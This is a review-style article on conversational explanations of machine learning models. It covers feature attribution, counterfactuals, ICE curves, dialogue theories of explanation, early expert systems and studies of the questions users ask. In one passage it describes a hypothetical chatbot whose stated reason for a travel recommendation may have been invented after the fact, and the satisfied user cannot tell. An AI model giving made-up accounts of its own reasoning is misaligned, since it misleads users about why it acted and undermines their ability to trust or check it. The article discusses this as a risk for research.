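# Conversational explanation of machine learning models: short answers, follow-up questions and when users stop asking

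## What a conversational explanation of a model is

A conversational explanation of a machine learning model is a series of turns, each one message by the user or the system, in which the system responds to the user's questions. The user gets a short answer about the model or one of its predictions and can then ask for more. Most explanations of models are instead a single chart or page of text that doesn't change. Research on both forms belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that develops methods for making the outputs of machine learning models understandable to people.

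### Why predictions need explaining

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called inputs or features, and returns a number or a category. A credit model takes an applicant's financial record and returns a score, and a medical model might take a list of symptoms and return the probability of flu. A training algorithm fits the function to past cases, so developers do not write it by hand. The result can contain millions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of reasons.

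An accurate model can still work for the wrong reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell whether online messages came from a discussion group on Christianity or one on atheism. It sorted 94% of unseen messages correctly. When they examined single predictions, they found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has no connection to either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. A model that depends on such a word will do badly on messages from elsewhere.

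Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, named three reasons why people might want an explanation of a decision about them: to understand why it was made, to contest it, and to learn what would have to change for a better result. They also held that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since interpreted the regulation more generously. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.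 The court added that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution is a list of how much each input pushed one prediction up or down. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from a base value and divides the gap between that value and the actual prediction among the inputs:

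f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the prediction, φ₀ is the base value, and each other term is the contribution of one of the M inputs. To find an input's contribution, SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much the prediction changes when that input is added, and averages the change over all possible orders. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, instead makes many altered copies of the case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the model as closely as possible near the original case, and the weights of that sum are the attribution.

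A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Wachter and colleagues gave the example of a lender that rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan for an income of £45,000. They wanted the change to be as small as possible, but warned that giving several alternatives may help more than giving only the smallest change, which may involve something the person cannot alter.

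An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a curve for every case, because the average of the curves can be misleading. In one of their simulated datasets, raising a certain input raised the prediction for some cases and lowered it for others, so the average curve was almost flat, as though the input had no effect.

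### An invented credit example

The following example is invented, though it borrows its setting from a credit task that Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, gave to the participants in their studies. A bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank approves anyone who reaches 50. The model has four inputs: late payments, number of credit accounts, income and length of credit history. A reference applicant with no late payments and four accounts scores 46. Our applicant has three late payments, seven accounts, a higher income and a credit history of the same length, and scores 31. A feature attribution, with the reference applicant's score as its base value, looks like this:

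| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Score of the reference applicant | 46 |
| Three late payments | −12 |
| Seven credit accounts | −8 |
| Income | +5 |
| Length of credit history | 0 |
| Score of our applicant | 31 |

Suppose the applicant can ask a system questions instead of reading a table. The applicant asks, "Why 31?", and the system replies that late payments lowered the score by 12 points and the number of accounts lowered it by 8, while income raised it by 5. The applicant then asks, "Should I open more accounts?" The system computes an ICE curve. With everything else fixed, the score peaks at 39 with four accounts, is 31 with seven, and keeps falling after that, so the answer is no.

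The applicant then asks, "What would bring me to 50?" Answering this takes a counterfactual explanation. With no late payments, the score would be 43, which is still too low. Going down to four accounts as well would raise it to 51. The applicant can't undo a late payment, so in practice part of this advice is to wait until the late payments drop off the record. Finally, the applicant asks, "Is this true for everyone?" It isn't, because in this model the scores of applicants with long credit histories peak at six accounts instead of four.

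The attribution alone answers only the question "Why 31?" SHAP gets the −8 for accounts by comparing our applicant with the reference applicant, so it runs the model only with four or seven accounts, never with eight. A different model whose score rose again at eight or more accounts would produce exactly the same table. An applicant who took the minus sign to mean "too few accounts" would open another one and lose points. Experiments have recorded misreadings of this kind.

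The table is also an unreliable guide to reaching 50. Adding back the 12 and the 8 gives the right total of 51 here, but only because late payments and accounts act independently of each other in this part of the model, which the applicant can't know. The zero beside credit history can also mislead, because it appears only because the two applicants have histories of the same length. A longer history would still change the effect of the accounts.

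Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, that users of some attribution methods, including SHAP, have no guarantee of beating random guesses about whether raising an input will raise the model's output. The theorem applies to any reasonably flexible class of models, including neural networks, and to any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the gap between the prediction and the base value. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's contribution depends on that input alone.

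This is a worst-case result, so some attributions can still point the right way, and for linear models they reliably do. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend first settling what the user wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. The system in the credit example does this when it traces the curve for the number of accounts.

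The scope of an explanation is the set of questions it can be used to answer correctly. The first four rows below follow how Xuan and colleagues sorted their questions. The last row holds because all three explanations describe a single applicant.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered most for this score? | Yes | No | No |
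| Did an input's present value push the score up or down? | Yes | No | No |
| Would raising an input raise the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What would bring the score to 50? | No | Yes | Yes, if changing one input is enough |
| Does the same hold for other applicants? | No | No | No |

### Static explanation, dashboard and conversation

An applicant who receives only the table of points has a static explanation, which comes once, in a fixed form, with no way to ask for more. Even a ten-page report with the attribution, the curve and the counterfactual would be static. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024), one group of participants received a static report that listed every available answer at once. A second group could call up the same answers one at a time by clicking on prepared questions.

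A dashboard is a screen where the user picks from several ready-made explanations, without a dialogue. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built one for loan decisions, with a tab for each of five explanation methods. Our applicant would have to know to look for the answer to "Should I open more accounts?" under ICE curves rather than attributions. In a conversation, the applicant asks the question and the system chooses the method. The study also included a conversational version, with the same five methods behind a menu of questions, and another in which users typed whatever they liked and a large language model selected the method.

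So a conversational explanation does not require free typing. If users can pick questions from a menu, the conversation resembles a dashboard with better-labelled tabs. But users still choose by question, and their earlier questions and the answers stay in view. Which of these features a conversation had matters when interpreting an experiment that compares it with a dashboard.

### Questions, stopping and measurement

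An information need is what the user wants to find out, whether or not they can put it into words. Someone who asks "Why 31?" may want to know how to get the credit, and the wording of the question is only a clue to that. A follow-up question builds on an earlier answer in the same conversation. For example, "Should I open more accounts?" is a follow-up question because the applicant would probably not have thought of it without hearing that the accounts had taken away 8 points.

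The stopping point is when the user stops asking questions. If our applicant leaves after "Why 31?", the reason may be satisfaction, boredom, or a mistaken belief that another account will help, and a log of the conversation would look the same in all three cases. A study's rules can also shift the stopping point. For example, He and colleagues let users leave their menu-based conversation only after seeing at least two different explanations.

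Researchers often test whether people understand a model with a simulation task, in which people predict the model's output for new cases. For example, a participant might see an applicant with one late payment and five accounts and have to say whether the model would approve them. Some people will guess well without any explanation because they know how credit works. Mindlin and colleagues, whose model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, therefore tested their participants both before and after the explanations. The task does not show whether participants could describe how the model works inside.

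Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can be easy to follow and still be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for explanations that are faithful near the case in question, and pointed out that this does not make them faithful to the model as a whole. For example, "The score peaks at four accounts" is faithful for our applicant but false for someone with a long credit history. A conversational system can also introduce errors when it puts the output of an explanation method into words. Response-to-tool faithfulness is how well the wording matches that output.

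Over-reliance means following a model's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To measure both, He and colleagues had participants judge each loan application alone, then showed them the model's advice, with or without explanations, and let them change their answer. How often people agree with the model is a poor measure of over-reliance by itself, because following good advice also raises that figure. The researchers therefore looked at cases where the participant and the model disagreed at first and one of them was right. They counted how often participants switched when the model was right and how often they kept their answer when they were right themselves.

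Researchers can use these measures to study whether conversation helps people understand a model better than a static explanation or a dashboard does. The harder question is whether people have what they needed when they stop asking questions.

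## Theories of explanation as dialogue

The idea of explaining through short answers and follow-up questions is older than machine learning and comes from philosophers and psychologists who studied how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from these fields and presented the main findings to computer scientists. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive (they address why one thing happened instead of another), selected (they give one or two causes out of many) and social (they depend on what the explainer thinks the listener already knows). He also complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.

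### Why a short answer can be enough

A "why" question usually implies a comparison with an unstated alternative, which Miller calls the foil. Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, borrowed an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the speaker stresses "Adam", the question is why nobody else ate it. If the stress is on "apple", the question is why he didn't eat something else, and if it is on "eat", why he didn't do something else with the apple.

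The credit applicant's question "Why 31?" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean "Why 31 rather than the reference applicant's 46?" or "Why 31 rather than the 50 I needed?" The first calls for a list of differences between the two people, and the second for a change that would have led to approval. A feature attribution always makes the comparison with the reference applicant, because whoever set it up chose the base value in advance.

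Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that answering one requires only identifying the difference between two cases. An explainer can therefore answer it completely without knowing every cause of the event. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that another philosopher, David-Hillel Ruben, doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive and thought that traditional theories could handle those that are. Even if he is right, explaining one case is still simpler than explaining a whole model.

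But two cases can differ in dozens of ways, so the explainer still has to choose which differences to mention. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose account Miller follows, treated explanation as a form of conversation. The explainer first works out why something happened and then tells somebody, which should close a gap in that person's knowledge. Even a true and important cause is useless to someone who already knows it. Miller describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then had to explain the assault to someone who already knew about George, someone who knew about the circumstances of the fight, or someone who knew about neither. They picked causes they believed the listener didn't know.

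Hilton took his rules for good explanations from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a cooperative conversation follow four maxims:

- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- **Quantity:** say as much as the conversation requires, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxim of quantity is the main argument for short answers. Grice tied the right amount of information to the stage a conversation has reached, so a reply that would be too brief as the last word can be right as the first. Extra detail takes time to read and can also change what listeners conclude, because they assume the speaker had a reason for including it. Miller reports a study in which Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his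 grades. Other participants received the same figure along with irrelevant facts about David. The irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme, raising them when David studied 3 hours and lowering them when he studied 31. This dilution effect disappeared in a later study, in which the researchers told participants that a random draw had produced the facts.

Miller infers that including minor causes in explanations of AI will also weaken the important ones. This is plausible, but the experimenters deliberately chose irrelevant facts about David, whereas every input in a credit report may matter to some applicant. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for leaving out irrelevant facts than for leaving out minor causes.

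Explanation as dialogue does not require a chat window. Miller points out that people can also ask questions by clicking on part of a chart, and that the answer can be another chart. An explainer who knows exactly what the listener needs to know can follow the maxims in a single turn. A bank that explains scores to thousands of strangers does not know what each of them needs, and their follow-up questions are one way to find out.

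### Finding out whether the answer worked

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding, the process by which people in conversation check that they have understood each other. Speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Evidence of understanding can be a nod, an "OK", or a next remark that fits what came before. When our applicant hears that the number of accounts lowered the score and asks "Should I open more accounts?", the question reveals a possible misreading. An "OK" would have hidden it, and the publisher of a static explanation would not have received the question.

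*Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing et al., 2021) argues that the explainer and the explainee construct an explanation together, a process it calls co-construction. Throughout, the explainer engages in monitoring, which is watching for signs that the explainee is following or lost, and scaffolding, which is adjusting the help to what the explainee can manage at that moment and withdrawing it as they improve. On this view, the explainee's questions and hesitations help determine what the explanation will contain.

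Walton's example of a good explanation fits this description. Arlene shows her colleague Bob how the office photocopier works. Bob knows photocopiers in general, so she can skip most of the manual, and he can ask about what he needs, such as how to copy one-sided originals onto both sides of the page. Walton warns that if two people share too little knowledge, the explanation becomes very long or fails.

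### Expert systems that took questions

Programmers began building explainers of this kind in the 1970s for expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human experts. MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating infections. When it requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had led to a conclusion. Walton calls this a trace explanation because it retraces the program's chain of inferences. He notes that it may not help a user who lacks the expert's knowledge. What he calls a deep explanation also takes account of what the user knows, which is much harder to program.

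Researchers later built systems to recover when an explanation failed. In 1989, Johanna Moore and William Swartout presented a "reactive" explainer that recorded the plan behind each reply, including its purpose and the alternatives the program had not chosen. If the user typed "Huh?", the program could go back to the plan and try another approach, such as giving an example. Miller describes a related system by Moore and Cécile Paris, who rejected fixed templates because a program following one cannot repair a misunderstanding. Their program modeled how each statement should affect the hearer's state of mind.

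Alison Cawsey's EDGE program explained complex principles through dialogue. It kept a record of the user's knowledge and level of expertise, which it updated when, for instance, the user asked for clarification. Its menu included a "what?" button for users who were confused but could not say why, and the program then guessed the cause. Cawsey tried EDGE on only a few people, without a formal comparison, so her work showed that such a dialogue was possible but gave little evidence of how well it worked.

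Interest in dialogue then faded, and Miller guesses that the move to machine learning was responsible. An expert system's steps are fairly easy to discuss one at a time, while researchers who study neural networks first have to turn millions of numbers into something a person can read.

### When is an explanation complete?

These theories suggest a simple rule for when to stop: an explanation is complete when the explainee has no further questions. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*, give a simplified version of Walton's model that contains this rule. The explainer has transferred understanding after responding to every question and challenge, once the user has no further demands. The argument behind the rule has several steps:

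1. The purpose of an explanation is to fill gaps in the explainee's understanding.
2. People notice the gaps they have.
3. People who notice a gap can put it into a question.
4. People who have a question ask it.
5. The explainer's answers are correct and fill the gaps they address.
6. So when the questions stop, no gaps remain.

The conclusion follows, but steps 2 to 5 are all claims about how people and systems behave, and each can be false.

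Cawsey's button was for users who know they are confused but can't turn that into a question. It doesn't help users who don't realize that anything is missing. For example, a credit applicant who never asks "Is this true for everyone?" may pass on the advice about four accounts to a friend with a long credit history, for whom it is wrong.

Other people stop because they wrongly believe they have understood. An applicant who misreads the −8 for accounts as a reason to open more accounts has no further questions. Walton warns that confidence that one has understood can be highly misleading. Psychologists have measured a general tendency for people to overrate how well they understand things, which they call the illusion of explanatory depth.

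The answer itself may also be at fault. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes a user, David, who asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination for a weekend trip. The chatbot replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. David is satisfied and asks nothing more, though he cannot tell whether his preferences produced the recommendation or the chatbot came up with the reason afterwards.

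People also give up, as Margaret does in another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios. She is 72 and uses a health app that flags something for her to discuss with her doctor. She asks what she said that caused the worry, and the app replies with her fatigue frequency, her average blood pressure and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads this twice, puts the phone down, and doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment. A log of the exchange would contain one question and one accurate answer, with no sign of a problem. Margaret and David are composites adapted from earlier studies, so their scenarios show how a conversation can end badly but not how often this happens.

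Letting users decide when an explanation is good enough can be defended in some cases. An applicant who only wants to know whether to reapply this month is the best judge of when that question has been answered, and can get what they came for while still understanding the model poorly. But this holds only for people who know what information they need and don't stop asking because another question seems like too much effort.

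### Testing the listener

Walton's 2004 theory requires more of a successful explanation than that the listener has no further questions. The listener must understand its premises and each inference, and must now understand what they originally asked about. Walton tied understanding to what people have openly accepted in the conversation, because private beliefs are hard to establish. He did not try to say how to judge success in a particular case.

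Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, divides an explanation dialogue into opening, explanation and closing stages. In the closing stage, the dialogue shifts to an examination that tests whether the listener has understood. Miller connects this with the philosopher Michael Scriven's argument that answering new questions about a subject is better evidence of understanding than repeating what one has heard.

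In the credit example, the system might ask, "What would happen to your score if you opened an eighth account?" An applicant who expects a rise has misread the explanation, and the system can return to that point. This simulation task can expose false confidence, and it can help people who didn't know what to ask by raising the question for them. It would not reveal that David's chatbot had invented its reason, since he could pass a test on a wrong explanation.

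Examinations also have practical drawbacks. One correct answer shows understanding of only a small part of a model, and somebody has to decide which parts matter. A bank customer may resent a quiz, and someone as discouraged as Margaret is unlikely to stay for one. According to Miller, Walton included a rule that lets the dialogue end for practical reasons. Without it, a listener who keeps failing to understand could ask for explanations forever.

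Bodlović and colleagues doubt that doctors want understanding from a diagnostic system. In their example, a 32-year-old woman has dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough, and the system diagnoses autoimmune hemolytic anemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells. The doctor asks why it isn't acute leukemia, and the system replies that leukemia would leave some of the blood results unexplained. The doctor is looking for reasons to accept or reject this diagnosis for this patient. Knowing what the diagnosis would be if the patient had once been addicted to drugs doesn't help, because she never was.

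They concede that other hypothetical questions are useful. A doctor who can't say how the diagnosis would change without the fever may be unable to judge how much the fever matters in that case. This weakens their objection to examinations, but it means the questions have to suit the user's purpose.

### How formal protocols end a dialogue

A designer who puts any of these theories into software has to specify who may say what and when the conversation ends. Researchers call these rules a dialogue protocol. Miller describes Arioua and Croitoru's protocol, which formalises Walton's model. It tracks what each party has accepted and already understands, which prevents circular explanations, and it lets the user ask for an explanation of an explanation.

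Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, wrote a protocol for classifiers that use readable rules. The system begins by stating its prediction, for instance that a beer is a Blanche. The user can then make five kinds of request:

| Request | Example | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the prediction | Why Blanche? | The colour is pale and the bitterness is low. |
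| Reason against another class | Why not Porter? | It would be Porter if the colour were brown. |
| Alternative explanation | Can you give me a different one? | It would be Porter if the colour were brown and the strength were "session". |
| Detail | How high is "high" bitterness? | Between 47 and 250. |
| Definition | What is bitterness? | A harsh, acrid taste. |

Users can ask for a feature's definition or numerical range only once per explanation, and they can't return to an explanation after moving on to another. The dialogue ends when the user accepts or rejects the prediction, and it includes no examination and no move for a user who is still undecided.

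The trial of the protocol could not show whether users who accepted a prediction also understood it. Stepin and colleagues collected 60 dialogues about beer styles, basketball positions and thyroid disease. In 57 of them the user wanted an explanation, and these users made 331 requests. The dialogues averaged about 14 moves, and nearly all ended in acceptance. But the researchers had picked only cases that the classifier got right, so a user who trusted the system blindly would have made the same choice as one who had followed every step. One participant commented that the system "did not teach me about how these predictions are actually computed".

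Some participants also finished with questions the protocol didn't support. It could define features but not their values or the predicted classes. One person still didn't know what "session" strength meant, and another wanted to know what "hypothyroid" meant. Users who have to choose from a fixed set of requests may stop because their next question isn't in the set.

### The case for static explanation

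A good static explanation gives everyone the same information, including people who don't know what to ask. In a conversation, applicants who ask good questions learn more than those who don't, even if the bank treats them all alike. An auditor can also check a single document before the bank sends it out, but checking every answer that a dialogue system might produce is much harder. A table is also quick to scan, and its entries are easy to compare because they are all in view. Stepin and colleagues cite work by Rago and colleagues in which people generally preferred tables to text, and text to conversation.

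However, a static explanation covers only the questions its author expected. The credit applicant's table, for instance, had no answer to "Should I open more accounts?" The bank could add a curve for every input and several counterfactuals, but then the reader would have to search a longer document for the relevant part. Readers also start with different knowledge, so they understand the same text differently.

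A bank could combine the two forms by sending every applicant the same short, audited summary and then taking questions. Everyone would get the same minimum, but the answers would still need checking, and people who ask more would still learn more.

### The argument in 2026

In a recent position paper, Mathur and Desai argue that much of the research on conversational explanation still treats conversation as a way to deliver a finished explanation. They want researchers to study the whole sequence of turns as the explanation, including interruptions, rewordings and repairs. In their example, a university student named Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times because she misreads which term to isolate first. Each time, an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. An evaluator who rated the replies one by one would find all three accurate, but would miss that the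 second and third were useless to her.

The paper reports no experiment. Mathur and Desai call for studying explanations within real conversations and judging their tone and timing as well as accuracy. This would help identify cases like Margaret's, but a pleasant and well-timed reply can also make a weak reason more convincing. They acknowledge this risk in their discussion of David, whose chatbot sounded trustworthy partly because it referred back to what he had told it. They suggest that systems should show their uncertainty without disrupting the conversation, but leave open how to do so.

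## Interviews, surveys and collected questions

A conversational system has to be able to answer the questions its users have. In the trial of Stepin and colleagues' protocol, some users finished with questions that the five permitted requests did not cover. Other researchers have tried to find out what people want to know by interviewing them or by letting them ask anything and recording the questions.

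### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a list of questions that users might ask about an AI system, which they called a question bank. They began with existing explanation methods and worked out which questions each method could answer. A feature attribution, for example, mainly answers "why" questions. They then added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, which made nine types:

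| Type | What the user wants to know | Example from the credit case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learned from | Whose records did the bank use to train the model? |
| Output | What the output means and how to use it | Does 31 mean that I am likely to miss a payment? |
| Performance | How often the model is right | How often does it reject people who would have repaid? |
| How | How the model works in general | How does the model treat late payments? |
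| Why | The reasons for this prediction | Why 31? |
| Why not | The reasons it isn't a different one | Why 31 and not 50? |
| What if | The effect of a particular change | What if I opened an eighth account? |
| How to be that | What would produce a different prediction | What would bring me to 50? |
| How to still be this | Which changes would make no difference | How many late payments could drop off my record without changing the decision? |

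The answer to the last question is all three, because clearing the late payments would raise the score only to 43.

Liao and her co-authors used the list in interviews with 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, whose products included tools for doctors and supply chain managers. Most of them first listed the questions that users of one product would ask, then went through the types in the list. The researchers collected 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the nine types and 22 made sense only for a particular product. They used the remaining 24 to add five questions to the list: how the system will change, how to improve it, why it uses a certain feature, what a technical term means, and what results other people have had with it. The original list, based on explanation methods, had missed requests for definitions and some follow-up questions, both of which the researchers expected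 to come up naturally in a conversation.

"Why" questions came up for every product, often after a surprising result. One designer complained that LIME might show that a garment would sell badly because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would do better. The designers mentioned only three user questions about such hypothetical changes, although they thought answers could be useful.

These are designers' impressions of their users, and all the designers worked for one company. The low count for hypothetical questions may also reflect what users were familiar with, since few commercial products could answer such questions at the time. Liao and colleagues point to earlier work suggesting that people ask for new kinds of explanation once they know about them.

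For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) asked nine doctors and research nurses to imagine a system that predicts unplanned hospital admissions and to say what they would ask it. They collected 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person. The participant who asked 12 had extensive experience of AI, and the researchers noticed that such experience affected how many questions people thought of and how varied they were. This is a problem for conversational explanation because the people who know least about AI may also ask the fewest questions. Some questions went beyond the model. The participant who asked 12, for example, wanted to know what had worked for similar patients, which requires evidence about treatments.

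### What practitioners say they want

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that people want a dialogue. It reports 30-minute interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation methods in their work: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. When the interviewers asked what would make explanations comfortable to use every day, 24 brought up interactive dialogue themselves. One of the other two also wanted it when asked.

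All 26 participants liked getting some understanding of complex models, and 21 liked seeing which features counted for or against a prediction. Their main complaints were that they couldn't have a conversation about an explanation (25), follow it up (24) or ask their own questions (23). Many imagined talking to a model as they would to a colleague whose diagnosis they wanted to understand. 24 also disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was, and 24 wanted a dialogue system to tell them. Only 17 wanted the system to choose the explanation method for them.

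All the interviewees had used LIME and SHAP. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the inner workings of any other method, including SHAP. Yet 21 looked at whether a feature's contribution was positive or negative, the part of the table that could mislead our credit applicant into opening another account. The interviews recorded opinions about explanations but did not test whether the interviewees read them correctly.

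The sample also limits who the findings apply to. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites these interviews as evidence of what non-experts want. The interviewees were not machine learning engineers, but they had all worked with explanation tools for about six months or more, so they may want different things from a bank customer who has never seen a feature attribution.

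A workshop talk, *Explanations*, describes a survey that asked domain experts why they did not use explanation techniques. They said explanations were static and inflexible, which made it hard to explore a model's behaviour. The speaker used this to argue for TalkToModel, a system that answers typed questions about a model. Four of the five collaborators named in the talk had also worked on the interviews with doctors and policy researchers, so the survey may not be independent of those interviews as evidence.

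People in these interviews were mostly describing a system they had never used. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) instead asked people which they preferred after trying both a conversation and a dashboard. Healthcare workers and machine learning graduate students answered five set questions about a diabetes model with each. Most found the conversation easier to use (82% of the healthcare workers and 85% of the students). When asked which they would be more likely to use in future, 73% of the healthcare workers but only 54% of the students chose the conversation, so ease of use evidently wasn't the only thing that mattered to the students.

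### What people asked a chatbot about the Titanic

For *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, Kuźba and Biecek (2020) built a chatbot that let people question a model that predicts whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. Users could enter their own details or play one of two ready-made passengers, and then type whatever they liked. The researchers collected more than 1,000 dialogues and analysed 621 from a two-week period, after removing irrelevant ones and those with fewer than three user messages. They counted how many dialogues included each type of question.

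| Question type | Example | Dialogues | Share of 621 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Why is my chance so low? | 73 | 11.8% |
| What if | What if I'm older? | 72 | 11.6% |
| What the system knows | What do you know about me? | 57 | 9.2% |
| The data | How many women survived? | 54 | 8.7% |
| Importance of a feature | Does gender influence the survival chance? | 31 | 5.0% |
| How to improve | What should I do to survive? | 24 | 3.9% |
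| Comparison of groups | Which class has the highest survival chance? | 22 | 3.5% |
| Best or worst cases | Who is most likely to survive? | 20 | 3.2% |
| The model itself | Its algorithm, code or accuracy | 14 | 2.3% |
| Contrast between two cases | Why two passengers have different predictions | 1 | 0.2% |

The shares are surprisingly low. The counts add up to 368, so at least 253 of the 621 dialogues (41%) contained none of these types of question. Those users may have only entered passengers' details and read the predictions. Most users came from the data science community, so unfamiliarity with models is unlikely to be the main reason.

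"What if" questions were almost as common as "why" questions, although the IBM designers had hardly mentioned them. The chatbot could answer them, and some users may have seen a demonstration of it beforehand. The chatbot also encouraged the third most common question by suggesting it with a button.

Only one dialogue contained an explicit question about why two passengers had different predictions, but users made comparisons in other ways. "Why is my chance so low?" implies a comparison with some higher chance. Users also compared cases without asking "why", for instance by typing "what about Jack" or by entering another passenger's details and requesting a new prediction. The lack of explicit contrastive questions therefore need not conflict with Miller's finding that everyday explanations are contrastive.

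Kuźba and Biecek did not count the questions their chatbot failed to answer, but its design shows which kinds it probably could not handle. They built it to give predictions, feature attributions and ICE curves, and to list the model's variables. Questions about the dataset or the algorithm fell outside these functions, though they added more functions after reading early dialogues. Users also asked about nationality, race and income, which the model did not use. Ideally, the chatbot would tell them this, and it might also mention that ticket class and fare are strongly correlated with income.

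### Have the questions changed?

Later studies have mostly added to the question bank. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image search system on museum collections for about 25 minutes each. The historians were not prompted to ask for explanations. The researchers matched their remarks to the bank and found 11 questions missing from it, such as what a button does, which museum a picture comes from, who made the system and whether it learns from the person using it. The researchers also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart, so counts by type depend partly on who does the sorting.

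People a system might affect also ask about its purpose and consequences. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. Each had to vote on whether to adopt either an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work or a wristband that detects falls. Before voting, they could question a researcher for 15 minutes, and then for another 15 minutes with a shortened version of the question bank in front of them.

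Participants asked 69 questions about the context, such as why anyone wanted to introduce the system, and 89 about its use, including whether you can shower with the wristband on. Another 43 were about the data, and 187 were about the system's features, output, errors and other specifications. Most of the data questions, and many of those about specifications, came only after participants had seen the bank of sample questions. Such a list can therefore help people who don't know what to ask, but it also makes their questions a less reliable guide to what they originally wanted to know. The participants saw no individual predictions, so the study provides little evidence about how often people ask "why" or "what if".

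In a more recent study, many questions were about the explanation itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, showed people from a range of academic disciplines an explanation of how a model had classified an image, and let them discuss it with a chatbot. In 40 conversations they asked 358 questions:

- 168 (47%) were about the explanation in front of them, such as what the colours in a SHAP image mean.
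- 87 (24%) were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is.
- 103 (29%) went further, for example to other explanation methods or to what would happen if part of the animal were hidden.

In the original question bank, explanations serve as the answers, so few of the questions are about how to read an explanation or whether it could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues' participants also needed answers about the explanations themselves, like the practitioners who wanted to know how accurate their explanations were.

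These additions don't prove that people's questions have changed since 2020, because each study used a different kind of system and a different group of people. Some newer experiments can't detect such a change. In the user study for *SimXAI* (2026), for instance, participants answered questions made from templates based on the 2020 categories.

### Preference and understanding

Interviews and collected questions are good evidence that many people want to ask about models and that a single chart leaves some of their questions unanswered. They don't show whether the answers help, and people's own impressions of this are unreliable.

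Schmude and colleagues asked their participants to rate their understanding of the system and their confidence in their vote, before asking questions and again after voting. Of the 23 who answered both times, 4 reported better understanding, 6 reported worse and 13 reported no change. Confidence rose for 9. A lower rating can be a sign of progress, since people may have discovered how much they didn't know. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Higher confidence without better understanding is more worrying in someone about to vote. Several participants said afterwards that they still hadn't understood everything relevant but couldn't say what was missing, even though they had been free to ask a researcher anything for half an hour. The researcher also lacked the information to answer some of the participants' questions.

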